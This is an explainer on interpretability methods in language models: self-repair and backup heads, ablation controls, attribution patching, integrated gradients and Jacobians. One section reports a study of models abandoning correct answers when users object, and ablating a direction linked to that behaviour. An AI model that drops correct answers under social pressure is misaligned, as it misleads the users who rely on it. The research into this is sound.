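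Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability methods based on counterfactuals systematically miss redundant causes. The outputs of the many neurons in an MLP layer are simultaneous causes, and some of them probably have similar effects. He also cites as evidence of redundancy that researchers can prune trained models, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance. The argument applies to any method that intervenes on one component among many, so a better replacement value would not solve the problem.

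### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues encountered preemption by accident. They had found three name movers and wanted to check that they hadn't missed any copies, so they ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail.

When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over. They picked the eight with the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended to both names equally and copied them, one attended mostly to the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. So the name movers have a large direct effect on the answer, but the behaviour barely depends on them.

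The MLP layers showed a similar pattern. Ablating any single MLP after the first left the model able to do the task, but ablating all of them together did not. Single ablations alone would have made these layers seem nearly irrelevant.

The backup heads led Wang and colleagues to propose two tests in addition to faithfulness. In these tests, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of components to remove from both M and C.

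- Completeness: F(C without K) should stay close to F(M without K) for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some K for which removing v as well as K makes a clear difference.

Suppose a model works like the "or" network and a researcher's circuit contains only a. The circuit is perfectly faithful, because a alone gives the right output. It fails completeness when K = {a}, because removing a makes the circuit output 0 while the full model still outputs 1. A circuit containing both a and b is complete. It is also minimal, because removing either component changes the output once the other is gone.

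The circuit for the name task has 26 heads. It seemed largely complete when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model. However, a greedy search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's after the same removal. The full model's normal logit difference was 3.56, so these gaps were large, and the circuit left out something that the model could use. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the 26-head circuit, and Wang and colleagues found its larger gaps only by removing heads by class and at random.

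### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had developed backup components because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random units so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its outputs from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer.

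In most layers and on most prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than removing its direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer has been ablated. This is erasure, as in the example where a later component added −a.

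At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The later layers' compensation was most closely related to the ablated layer's direct effect at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation for that layer came from the MLPs erasing less, rather than from other attention layers taking over. The experiment shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

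Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text, in models from several families. They defined self-repair for a token as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers measured this for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. They then looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and did the same in other models. Self-repair was clear on average for many heads in later layers, but rarely complete.

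Compensation by later components varies widely around the averages. For the same head, they could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Multiplying every late head's score by a fixed factor, such as three, would therefore not correct for the compensation.

One cause turned out to be the final normalisation, which researchers often treat as a technicality. It divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. An influential head often pushes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the stream. The new factor S′ is smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

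change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. In some cases, zeroing a helpful head even raised the correct token's logit.

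This rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda elsewhere describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different fraction. They caution that it is only a rough guide.

Another cause was a small set of neurons that partly cancel the head's effect and cancel less of it after the ablation. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

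Neither cause involves a dedicated backup component. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair may follow from "iterative inference", in which each layer revises a provisional answer in the residual stream. If a head normally performs a task and its output marks the task as done, removing the head also removes that mark, so a later head can perform the task. They found supporting evidence in heads whose effect shrinks when their own output is added back to their input. However, they had the impression that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't undergo self-repair, which counts against the hypothesis.

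Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit research, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still rank at the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. That is reasonable for finding most of a circuit. The name movers are an exception, since ablating all three together caused only a 5% drop. A researcher who measures both the direct effect and the ablation effect would notice such a case, because the two measurements would differ.

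### The interaction between a head and an MLP

Later work has tried to express such disagreements exactly. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, starts with one transformer block, where the MLP reads the stream after the attention head has added to it. Let r be the stream at that point, g(r) the MLP's output including the normalisation before it, and η the part of the head's output that the ablation removes. The MLP's output then changes by

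Δ = g(r − η) − g(r)

An estimate that treats the head and the MLP as independent leaves out this change. If the researcher also ablates part of the MLP's output, the error is whatever portion of Δ lies in the part that remains. The error is zero when the researcher ablates only the MLP, because the head comes first and η is zero. When the head is ablated,

Δ = −Jη − R, with the length of R at most Λ‖η‖²

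Here J is the Jacobian of g at r, and Λ bounds how sharply g curves between r − η and r. The term −Jη is first order in the size of the change and can be large even for a modest ablation. Only the remainder R is second order, although Khemais describes the whole interaction that way.

The effect of Δ on the logit equals self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda define it, if the block feeds the output directly without a final normalisation and the researcher ablates only the head. In the erasure example, the head adds x, and ablating it removes the neuron's response, so Δ is +0.7x. The formula therefore covers erasure and the opposite case, in which later parts do worse after the ablation, but it doesn't cover a backup head several layers later.

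For components in two different layers, Khemais uses the same interaction measure as for the "or" and "and" networks, the joint drop minus the sum of the two single drops. This takes four runs of the model, one normal, one with each component ablated alone, and one with both ablated. He measured the interaction between a head and an MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five versions of the name task with different names. Three of the five versions had a measurable interaction. With the names Sarah and Tom, the joint drop was 0.117 smaller than the sum of the single drops, so the pair behaved slightly more like the "and" network. He found no rule that predicts the sign. Five prompts are too few to show how common such interactions are, but the measurement is simple enough to repeat on many more.

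Khemais also explains why ablation and activation patching can disagree about a component even when there is no self-repair. In his simplified model, patching measures the difference between the component's values on two prompts, while ablation measures its value on one. A component that adds 3 to the score on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −3. The null result from patching shows only that the component's contribution is the same on both prompts.

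Khemais describes other 2026 work with similar conclusions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a patching score also contains an interaction term, which is negligible where the model behaves almost linearly. Gong and colleagues show that dormant backup components distort the scores from single ablations.

### Controls for a positive result

Redundancy makes null results hard to interpret. A large effect has its own problem, since damaging a network almost anywhere can harm its output. To show that an effect is specific, researchers compare it with the effect of another intervention:

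| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Ablates an equally large random set from the same layers | Removing that many components is enough |
| Matched random direction | Adds or removes a random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of that size is enough |
| Complement ablation | Removes everything in a group except the chosen part | Any part of the group would do |
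| Negative control | Repeats the procedure on a direction that should not matter | The procedure itself changes the behaviour |
| Double dissociation | Shows that A affects one behaviour and B another | One behaviour is simply easier to disrupt |

When an ablation removes a direction, the control needs to match the size of the change. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length. Projecting it out removes almost nothing, so ablating nearly any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the one the real ablation removes.

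*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these controls. The researchers added a vector for some concept to a model's activations at one of ten token positions, without changing the text, and asked the model which position they had altered, with "none" as a possible answer. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed below chance, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the model's success. The researchers then searched the middle layers for 32 "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports a position at all. Patching these heads changed the reports more than patching random sets of 32 heads from the same layers.

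For the complement ablation, they looked at how the added vector changes the information that each gate head reads. They split this change into pieces called modes by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices in order of size. Then they subtracted from the heads' outputs the contribution of the five largest modes, of all the other modes, or of the whole change. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model named the right position, for concepts it normally locates well.

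| Model | No ablation | Five leading modes removed | All other modes removed | Whole change removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 5.1 | 44.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7 | 13.5 | 81.2 | 13.9 |

Removing the five leading modes lowers accuracy nearly as much as removing the whole change, and removing the others has little effect. The five are therefore close to necessary and sufficient for whatever this part of the heads' output contributes. The amount removed does not explain this difference. In Llama, the other modes carried 47% of the squared length of this output, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 11.9 for the leading five. A specific effect need not be large. With the whole change removed, Llama still named the right position in more than half of the trials, so most of its accuracy does not depend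 on this signal.

The ablation gives less specific evidence about what the modes do. In Qwen, it reduced accuracy by 43.2 points and the share of trials in which the model named any position by 42.8 points. The model had almost stopped naming positions, rather than naming wrong ones.

Zou and colleagues looked for something like a double dissociation between reporting a change and locating it. They had also found one or two "router heads" per model, in a later layer, that help select the position. In the same run, they gave the gate heads their outputs from a run where the vector was at one position, and the router heads theirs from a run where it was at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%. Returning the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still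 carried a position. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the separation isn't complete, because the router heads also affect how often the model reports anything.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied why models abandon correct answers when a user objects. For each of eight models, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between activations before the model gave in and before it held firm on the same question. They then tested how well the direction predicted the outcome on held-out questions, with a minimum AUROC of 0.70 set in advance. As a positive control, they used the same method to look for a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one. This direction separated the prompts perfectly in all eight models, so a broken procedure would not explain a failure to find a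 capitulation direction.

They removed the direction at every layer in three of the models and counted how often each switched from a right answer to a wrong one:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switches, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

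In Qwen2.5-7B, switches fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. Withdrawn or unclear answers also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the drop in switches did not come from the model declining to answer. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had failed the AUROC test and served as the negative control. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude from its null result that the ablation removes a specific mechanism in the larger model rather than just disturbing the model.

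The control is weaker than that. Its interval includes −4.8, so it does not exclude an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. It also comes from a different model, which the procedure may disrupt less. Removing an equally long random vector from Qwen2.5-7B would be a more direct comparison. The Llama result is a more informative null because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points. However, the software used for the ablation produced repetitive text in 13% of the Llama episodes, with and without the ablation.

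Aamir and Bin Adil make a more careful claim. About three-quarters of the switches in Qwen2.5-7B survived the ablation, so they conclude only that the direction is causally involved in capitulation in that model, not that they have found the mechanism. We also can't infer from the surviving switches how much the direction contributes when the model is intact, because other components often compensate for an ablation.

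## Can a derivative stand in for an ablation, and why integrate it along a path?

Exact patching and ablation need a forward pass for each component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), too many to test one at a time. Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate all the effects at once. It usually finds most of the important components but can badly underestimate a few, because it assumes that the slope at the model's current state holds over the whole change. Integrating the derivative along a path avoids that assumption. But when several components change together along the path, a component's score no longer gives the effect of ablating it alone.

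### One slope for every component

Suppose a component has activation a on the current prompt and a′ on a contrasting prompt, and let δ = a′ − a. With F for the output metric, activation patching measures

Δ = F(a + δ) − F(a)

Now move the activation only a fraction t of the way, and let f(t) = F(a + tδ). A Taylor expansion around t = 0 gives

f(1) = f(0) + f′(0) + ½ f″(0) + …

By the chain rule, f′(0) is the gradient of F at a, multiplied entry by entry with δ and added up. Attribution patching keeps this term and drops the later ones:

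Δ ≈ gradient · δ

The same formula estimates the effect of an ablation if δ is the replacement value minus the activation a. For mean ablation, δ = μ − a, where μ is the average activation.

One forward pass on the current prompt gives the activation a of every component, and a second on the contrasting prompt gives a′. One backward pass then gives all the gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Exact patching would take 32,491 forward passes per prompt, one for each connection, while the estimate takes three passes in total.

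Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect, then measure the actual effects by patching, starting with the highest-ranked component. This reveals any overestimate, but a component whose estimate is far too low never gets tested, so underestimates are the more serious error.

### Where the slope misleads

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy compared estimated and exact scores for a model's connections. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they take to mean that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are.

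That conclusion is doubtful. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the exact and estimated scores must have had almost the same spread. The slope is low mainly because the scores are weakly correlated. Overestimates do occur, though. For one connection that Syed and colleagues examined closely, the effect levelled off on the way to the corrupted value, so the initial derivative overestimated the total effect.

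The opposite error comes from saturation, where a function is flat at the current value but steep further along. This often occurs in attention, where a head scores each token position by comparing a query with that position's key. If only one key changes, the softmax makes that position's weight α an S-shaped function of its score, with slope α(1 − α).

Suppose a weight α is 0.01 and a patch raises its score by 6. The weight rises to 0.80, a change of 0.79. The linear estimate of that change is α(1 − α) × 6 = 0.0099 × 6, or about 0.06, which is 13 times too small. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains, a small weight becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 here.

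In Pythia-12B, many of the components whose effects attribution patching underestimated were queries and keys, where patching changed the attention weights a lot. Other patches depend less on changes in the attention weights. When *Whose Effect Is It?* swapped the whole state at a position and froze the attention weights, 90% of the effect remained.

Estimates can also go wrong when positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output directly and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.9, so the total effect is 0.1. If the linear estimate of the later layer's response is 10% too large, it is −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. This kind of cancellation occurs in erasure, where later layers cancel what earlier ones wrote.

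### The two fixes in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, has a fix for each of these failures. For queries and keys, it computes the softmax exactly and uses a linear estimate only for the computation after it. The score is the true change in the attention weights times the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example above, it uses the true change of 0.79 instead of 0.06. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two more forward passes.

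GradDrop, the fix for cancellation, runs the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. The score is the sum of the absolute values of these L estimates, divided by L − 1.

Suppose the cancelling component in a 12-layer model has an indirect effect that runs through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves it at 0.01. The score is therefore 1.1/11 = 0.1, which matches the true effect only because of the numbers chosen here. GradDrop keeps such a component from falling to the bottom of the ranking, but its score isn't an accurate effect size in general.

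Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the computation each method needed to find and verify the most important components, and they report the gains as curves rather than a single percentage. Plain attribution patching beat every gradient-free alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components. For attention in Pythia-12B, on a prompt about a city and its country, most of the further improvement came from the query and key fix.

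On the same prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that plain attribution patching had underrated most. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop's extra backward passes are wasted when there is no cancellation to correct. Its benefit also shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the query and key fix. Over a dataset, they recommend the query and key fix alone for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less confident about whole layers, where the changes are larger and the network's response is probably less linear.

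To check for anything the ranking has missed, they also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among them.

### Adding up the derivative along a path

Instead of correcting particular failures, one can measure the slope all the way from the baseline to the actual activation. Let x be a list of activations x₁, …, xₙ and x′ their baseline values. Move all of them together, a fraction t of the way from x′ to x, and let f(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)). By the chain rule,

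f′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

with the derivatives taken at the point x′ + t(x − x′). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, f(1) − f(0) is the integral of f′ from 0 to 1. Therefore

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt

The integrals on the right make up the path-integrated Jacobian, which has a single row here because F is a single number. With several outputs, the same equation holds for each row, so multiplying the integrated matrix by the change in the activations gives the exact change in the outputs. Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts is a different operation, which has no fixed baseline.

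Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the terms of this sum in 2017 as integrated gradients, a way to score a model's inputs. The scores add up to the whole change in output, a property called completeness. This still holds if the function has a few kinks, such as those of ReLU neurons.

If only one component moves, its integrated gradient exactly equals its patching effect. But computing the integral then takes several forward and backward passes, while patching takes one forward pass. Integration saves computation only when many components move together, because each backward pass then contributes to all their scores.

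Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, extends the idea to internal units. The inputs move along the straight path, and each internal unit u changes as the network normally makes it change:

conductance of u = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u) · (du/dt) dt

At each small step along the path, this score multiplies the change in the unit by how strongly the output responds to the unit at that point. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) over any set of units that every route from input to output crosses exactly once. The whole residual stream at one layer, over all positions, is such a set, but the heads of one transformer layer are not, because the residual stream also carries information past them.

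### What the integral no longer tells apart

The two functions from the ablation example, min(1, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1), show a drawback of completeness. Ablating a alone left the first function's output unchanged and lowered the second's by 1. At a = b = 1, the derivative with respect to each component is 0 for the first function, which is flat there, and 1 for the second.

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a = b = t. The derivative of min(1, a + b) with respect to each component is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 afterwards. For max(0, a + b − 1), it is 0 until t = 0.5 and 1 afterwards. Integrating along the path therefore gives each component a score of 0.5 in both cases. The two scores add up to the full change of 1, so completeness holds, but they no longer distinguish a network where either component is enough from one where both are needed.

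The distinction disappears because the path divides the joint effect between the components. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) splits the effect of covering part of an image into first-order terms, higher-order terms for single features, and interactions between features. Integrating along a straight path divides the interactions among the features involved. For the product ab, removing either component from a = b = 1 removes the whole output, but integrating from (0, 0) gives each component 0.5. Keeping the derivatives at the separate steps recovers part of the distinction, because they are large early on the path for the first function and late for the second.

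"Saturation" therefore covers two situations. In min(1, a + b), the derivative of 0 correctly predicts that ablating a alone does nothing. The integrated score of 0.5 mispredicts that ablation, although it usefully shows that a takes part in the computation. The derivative fails as a substitute for a single ablation only in the attention example, where it mispredicts the effect of the patch itself.

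A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues generalizes this point. As *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes it, if an attribution method satisfies completeness and is also linear, its scores may predict a model's response to local changes no better than chance. Integrated gradients is one such method. It doesn't necessarily fail on every network, but completeness alone is no reason to trust it to predict the effect of an ablation.

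### Choosing a baseline and a path

The straight path from zero is one of many possible paths. The table below gives the scores of a and b for some others, all of which end at a = b = 1.

| Baseline and path | min(1, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), straight | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0, 0), first a and then b | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| (0, 0), first b and then a | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
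| (0.5, 0.5), straight | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0, 1), straight | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness, but changing the order in which the components move can shift all the credit from one to the other. The two functions get different scores again when the path starts from (0.5, 0.5), because the first function has already reached its maximum there. A path that starts from (0, 1) changes only a, so a's score equals the effect of ablating a.

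Choosing a baseline is therefore the same problem as choosing a replacement value in ablation. For language models, researchers usually take the baseline from a corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the common methods for scoring connections by gradients all need a corrupted prompt aligned with the original. Matched counterfactuals have the same limitation.

The points along the path between two prompts are blends of their token embeddings rather than text, so the derivatives there may depend on hidden pathways. Ordinary patching between the two prompts doesn't have this problem.

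### Computing the integral in steps

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over m points on the path, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Hanna and colleagues use the points t = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. With m = 5, this gives 0.4 for each component in min(1, a + b) and 0.6 for each component in max(0, a + b − 1). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts at t = 0 and leaves out t = 1, which would give 0.6 and 0.4 instead. The exact value is 0.5 for both functions, so the difference between them comes entirely from the choice of points. With 25 steps, Hanna and colleagues' rule gives 0.48 and 0.52.

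Completeness is a useful check here. With five steps, the two scores for the first function add up to 0.8 although the output changes by 1, so the steps are too coarse. Even when the total is right, the individual scores may be wrong, because their errors can cancel.

A single gradient also gives a better estimate when taken at the middle of the path than at one end. For F = u², moving u from 1 to 3 changes the output by 8. The slope at the start is 2, so multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an estimate of 4. The slope at the midpoint is 4, which gives 8. The midpoint estimate is exact for any quadratic function. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients in a language model came close to the exact effect at the readout position.

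### Edge attribution with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues applied the path idea to circuits. The older method, edge attribution patching, scores a connection from component u to component v as the change in u's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. Their version, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts.

Integrating along the path also makes the KL divergence usable as a loss, because its gradient is not zero at the blended prompts. At the clean prompt, the unpatched model is compared with itself, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero, so the older method gives every connection a score of 0.

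They compared the two methods with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task they chose circuits of 30 to 2,000 connections, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. With the task's own metric as the loss, EAP-IG matched or beat the older method on every task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
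| Choosing the right name | Both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance; exact patching soon passed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | Both were behind exact patching in circuits of up to 500 connections, but still passed 0.8 |
| Giving a later year | EAP-IG was ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital to country | EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | The older method's circuits failed completely below 1,000 connections |
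| Naming a category | The KL version recovered everything at 2,000 connections; the older method recovered about half |

On subject–verb agreement, the older method scored the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, even though the circuit could not work without it. It also selected many heads that had no incoming connections.

Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the exact patching effects more accurately than the older method, although one would expect greater accuracy to be the reason it does better. Its scores correlated better with the exact ones, at above 0.8 on every task, but the older method's ranking of all connections was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG was better mainly at identifying the top 50 or so connections, and a few crucial connections can decide whether a circuit works.

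EAP-IG's estimates can be inaccurate partly because it multiplies the total change in a component by an average gradient. Conductance instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the component's change in that step, then adds the products. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1, a unit has the value u = x², and the output is F = u². The output changes by 1, and the conductance of u is 1. EAP-IG's formula gives 0.88 with five steps and approaches 2/3 rather than 1 as the number of steps grows, because u doesn't change at a constant rate along the path.

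Interpolating each component's own output instead of the prompt would approach the correct value of 1 in this example. Marks and colleagues proposed such a method at about the same time. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as EAP-IG but took longer, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

On the category task, the circuit from the KL version did better than circuits from exact patching. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because the method may have left out components that normally make the model worse at the task. Omitting them can improve a circuit's score, but it makes the circuit a less complete description of the model.

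### Learning the path and correcting the estimate

Arora and colleagues learn the scores by gradient descent. At each training step, their method draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components near their normal values, and blends the rest with values from a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original output.

At the start all the scores are equal, so every component is blended equally. Each random k then corresponds to a point on a straight path, and the expected first update gives integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and a weighting by how often each k comes up. As the scores diverge, high-scoring components return to their normal values before the others, so the path is no longer straight and the scores no longer have to satisfy completeness. The scores then give the order in which to keep components, not each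 component's share of the output.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, go back to the Taylor expansion and add the next term. With H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the component's activation,

Δ ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

One more backward pass can compute Hδ without building the whole matrix. For large changes, the method divides the move into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error on the five most influential components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

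| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | Not run |

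The correction works well on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On the factual prompts, even several steps leave errors of 40% or more.

These remaining errors are puzzling because the integrated gradients in this comparison vary one head at a time, so with enough steps they should equal the exact patching effect. In Pythia-410M, however, the error was about 18.5% with 35 steps, slightly higher than with 10. Some of this error probably comes from something other than the curvature that the corrections address.

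Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. This curvature was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting for the neuron's own curvature alone produced errors above 750%. Correcting one nonlinear step, as AtP\* does for the softmax, can therefore leave much of the error if the patch also affects many later layers.

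The method's practical value is less clear than its diagnosis, because a correction takes at least one extra backward pass per component, while patching that component exactly takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang reduce the computation by correcting only components whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order term, but a researcher could patch those components exactly instead.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that on a given prompt, the estimation errors of many components have the same sign. They therefore exactly patch a small representative sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimates of all the components they haven't patched. They use the rest of their 256 exact patches per layer on the components with the largest estimates.

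In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time only for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14–18%, with exact patches for about 1% of the neurons in each tested layer. The sample has to be representative, because the error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks when Zhang, Zheng and Wang took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead.

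Both approaches found almost all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so the gain there is mostly in estimating the sizes of smaller effects. That matters much more to a researcher who wants to add up or compare many effects than to one who only needs a shortlist for ablation.

Errors also recur across prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, a correction learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the average effects by 75–79% in two models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. The earlier exact patches had concentrated on heads with large estimates, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang think biased the correction.

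## What does the Jacobian matrix show about how parts of a model drive each other?

Attribution patching and path integration score each component by its effect on one output number. Finding which parts of one layer affect which parts of another requires the full Jacobian matrix. Like any derivative, it describes large changes, such as ablations, only where the network is close to linear.

### How to read the matrix

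Suppose two activations, a and b, feed into two later ones, p and q, with this Jacobian on the current input:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 0 |
| q | 4 | 5 |

The entry in row q and column a is 4, so raising a by 0.01 raises q by about 0.04. The row for q, (4, 5), is the gradient of q and shows how q responds to a and b. The column for a, (3, 4), shows how a affects p and q. The zero in row p and column b means that p does not respond to a small change in b on this input, though it may on another.

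Entries also depend on units. If we measured *a* in units one tenth the size, its values would be ten times as large and its column would shrink to (0.3, 0.4), but the network would compute the same thing.

The row for q has length (norm) √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4. To first order, this is the most that q can change per unit of change in (a, b). Only a nudge in the direction (4, 5) changes q this much, and a nudge in the direction (5, −4) leaves q unchanged.

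Singular value decomposition ranks input directions by how much they change all the outputs together. Each right singular vector is an input direction, the matching left singular vector is the output direction it produces, and the singular value is the amplification. Here, a nudge of length 1 that raises a and b equally changes the output by 6.7, and q rises three times as much as p. A nudge of the same length that raises a and lowers b equally changes the output by 2.2. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, is 50/45, or about 1.1. A value near 1 means that one direction dominates.

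In a real model such as Llama 3.2 3B, whose embeddings have 3,072 numbers, the Jacobian from one token's embedding to the final vector has about 9.4 million entries and takes 3,072 backward passes to compute. When only one direction of the output matters, a vector-Jacobian product needs just one backward pass, run from the dot product of the output with a chosen vector v. The result is vᵀJ, the sum of the rows of J weighted by the entries of v. In the example above, v = (1, 1) gives (7, 5).

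### Which tokens does a prediction respond to?

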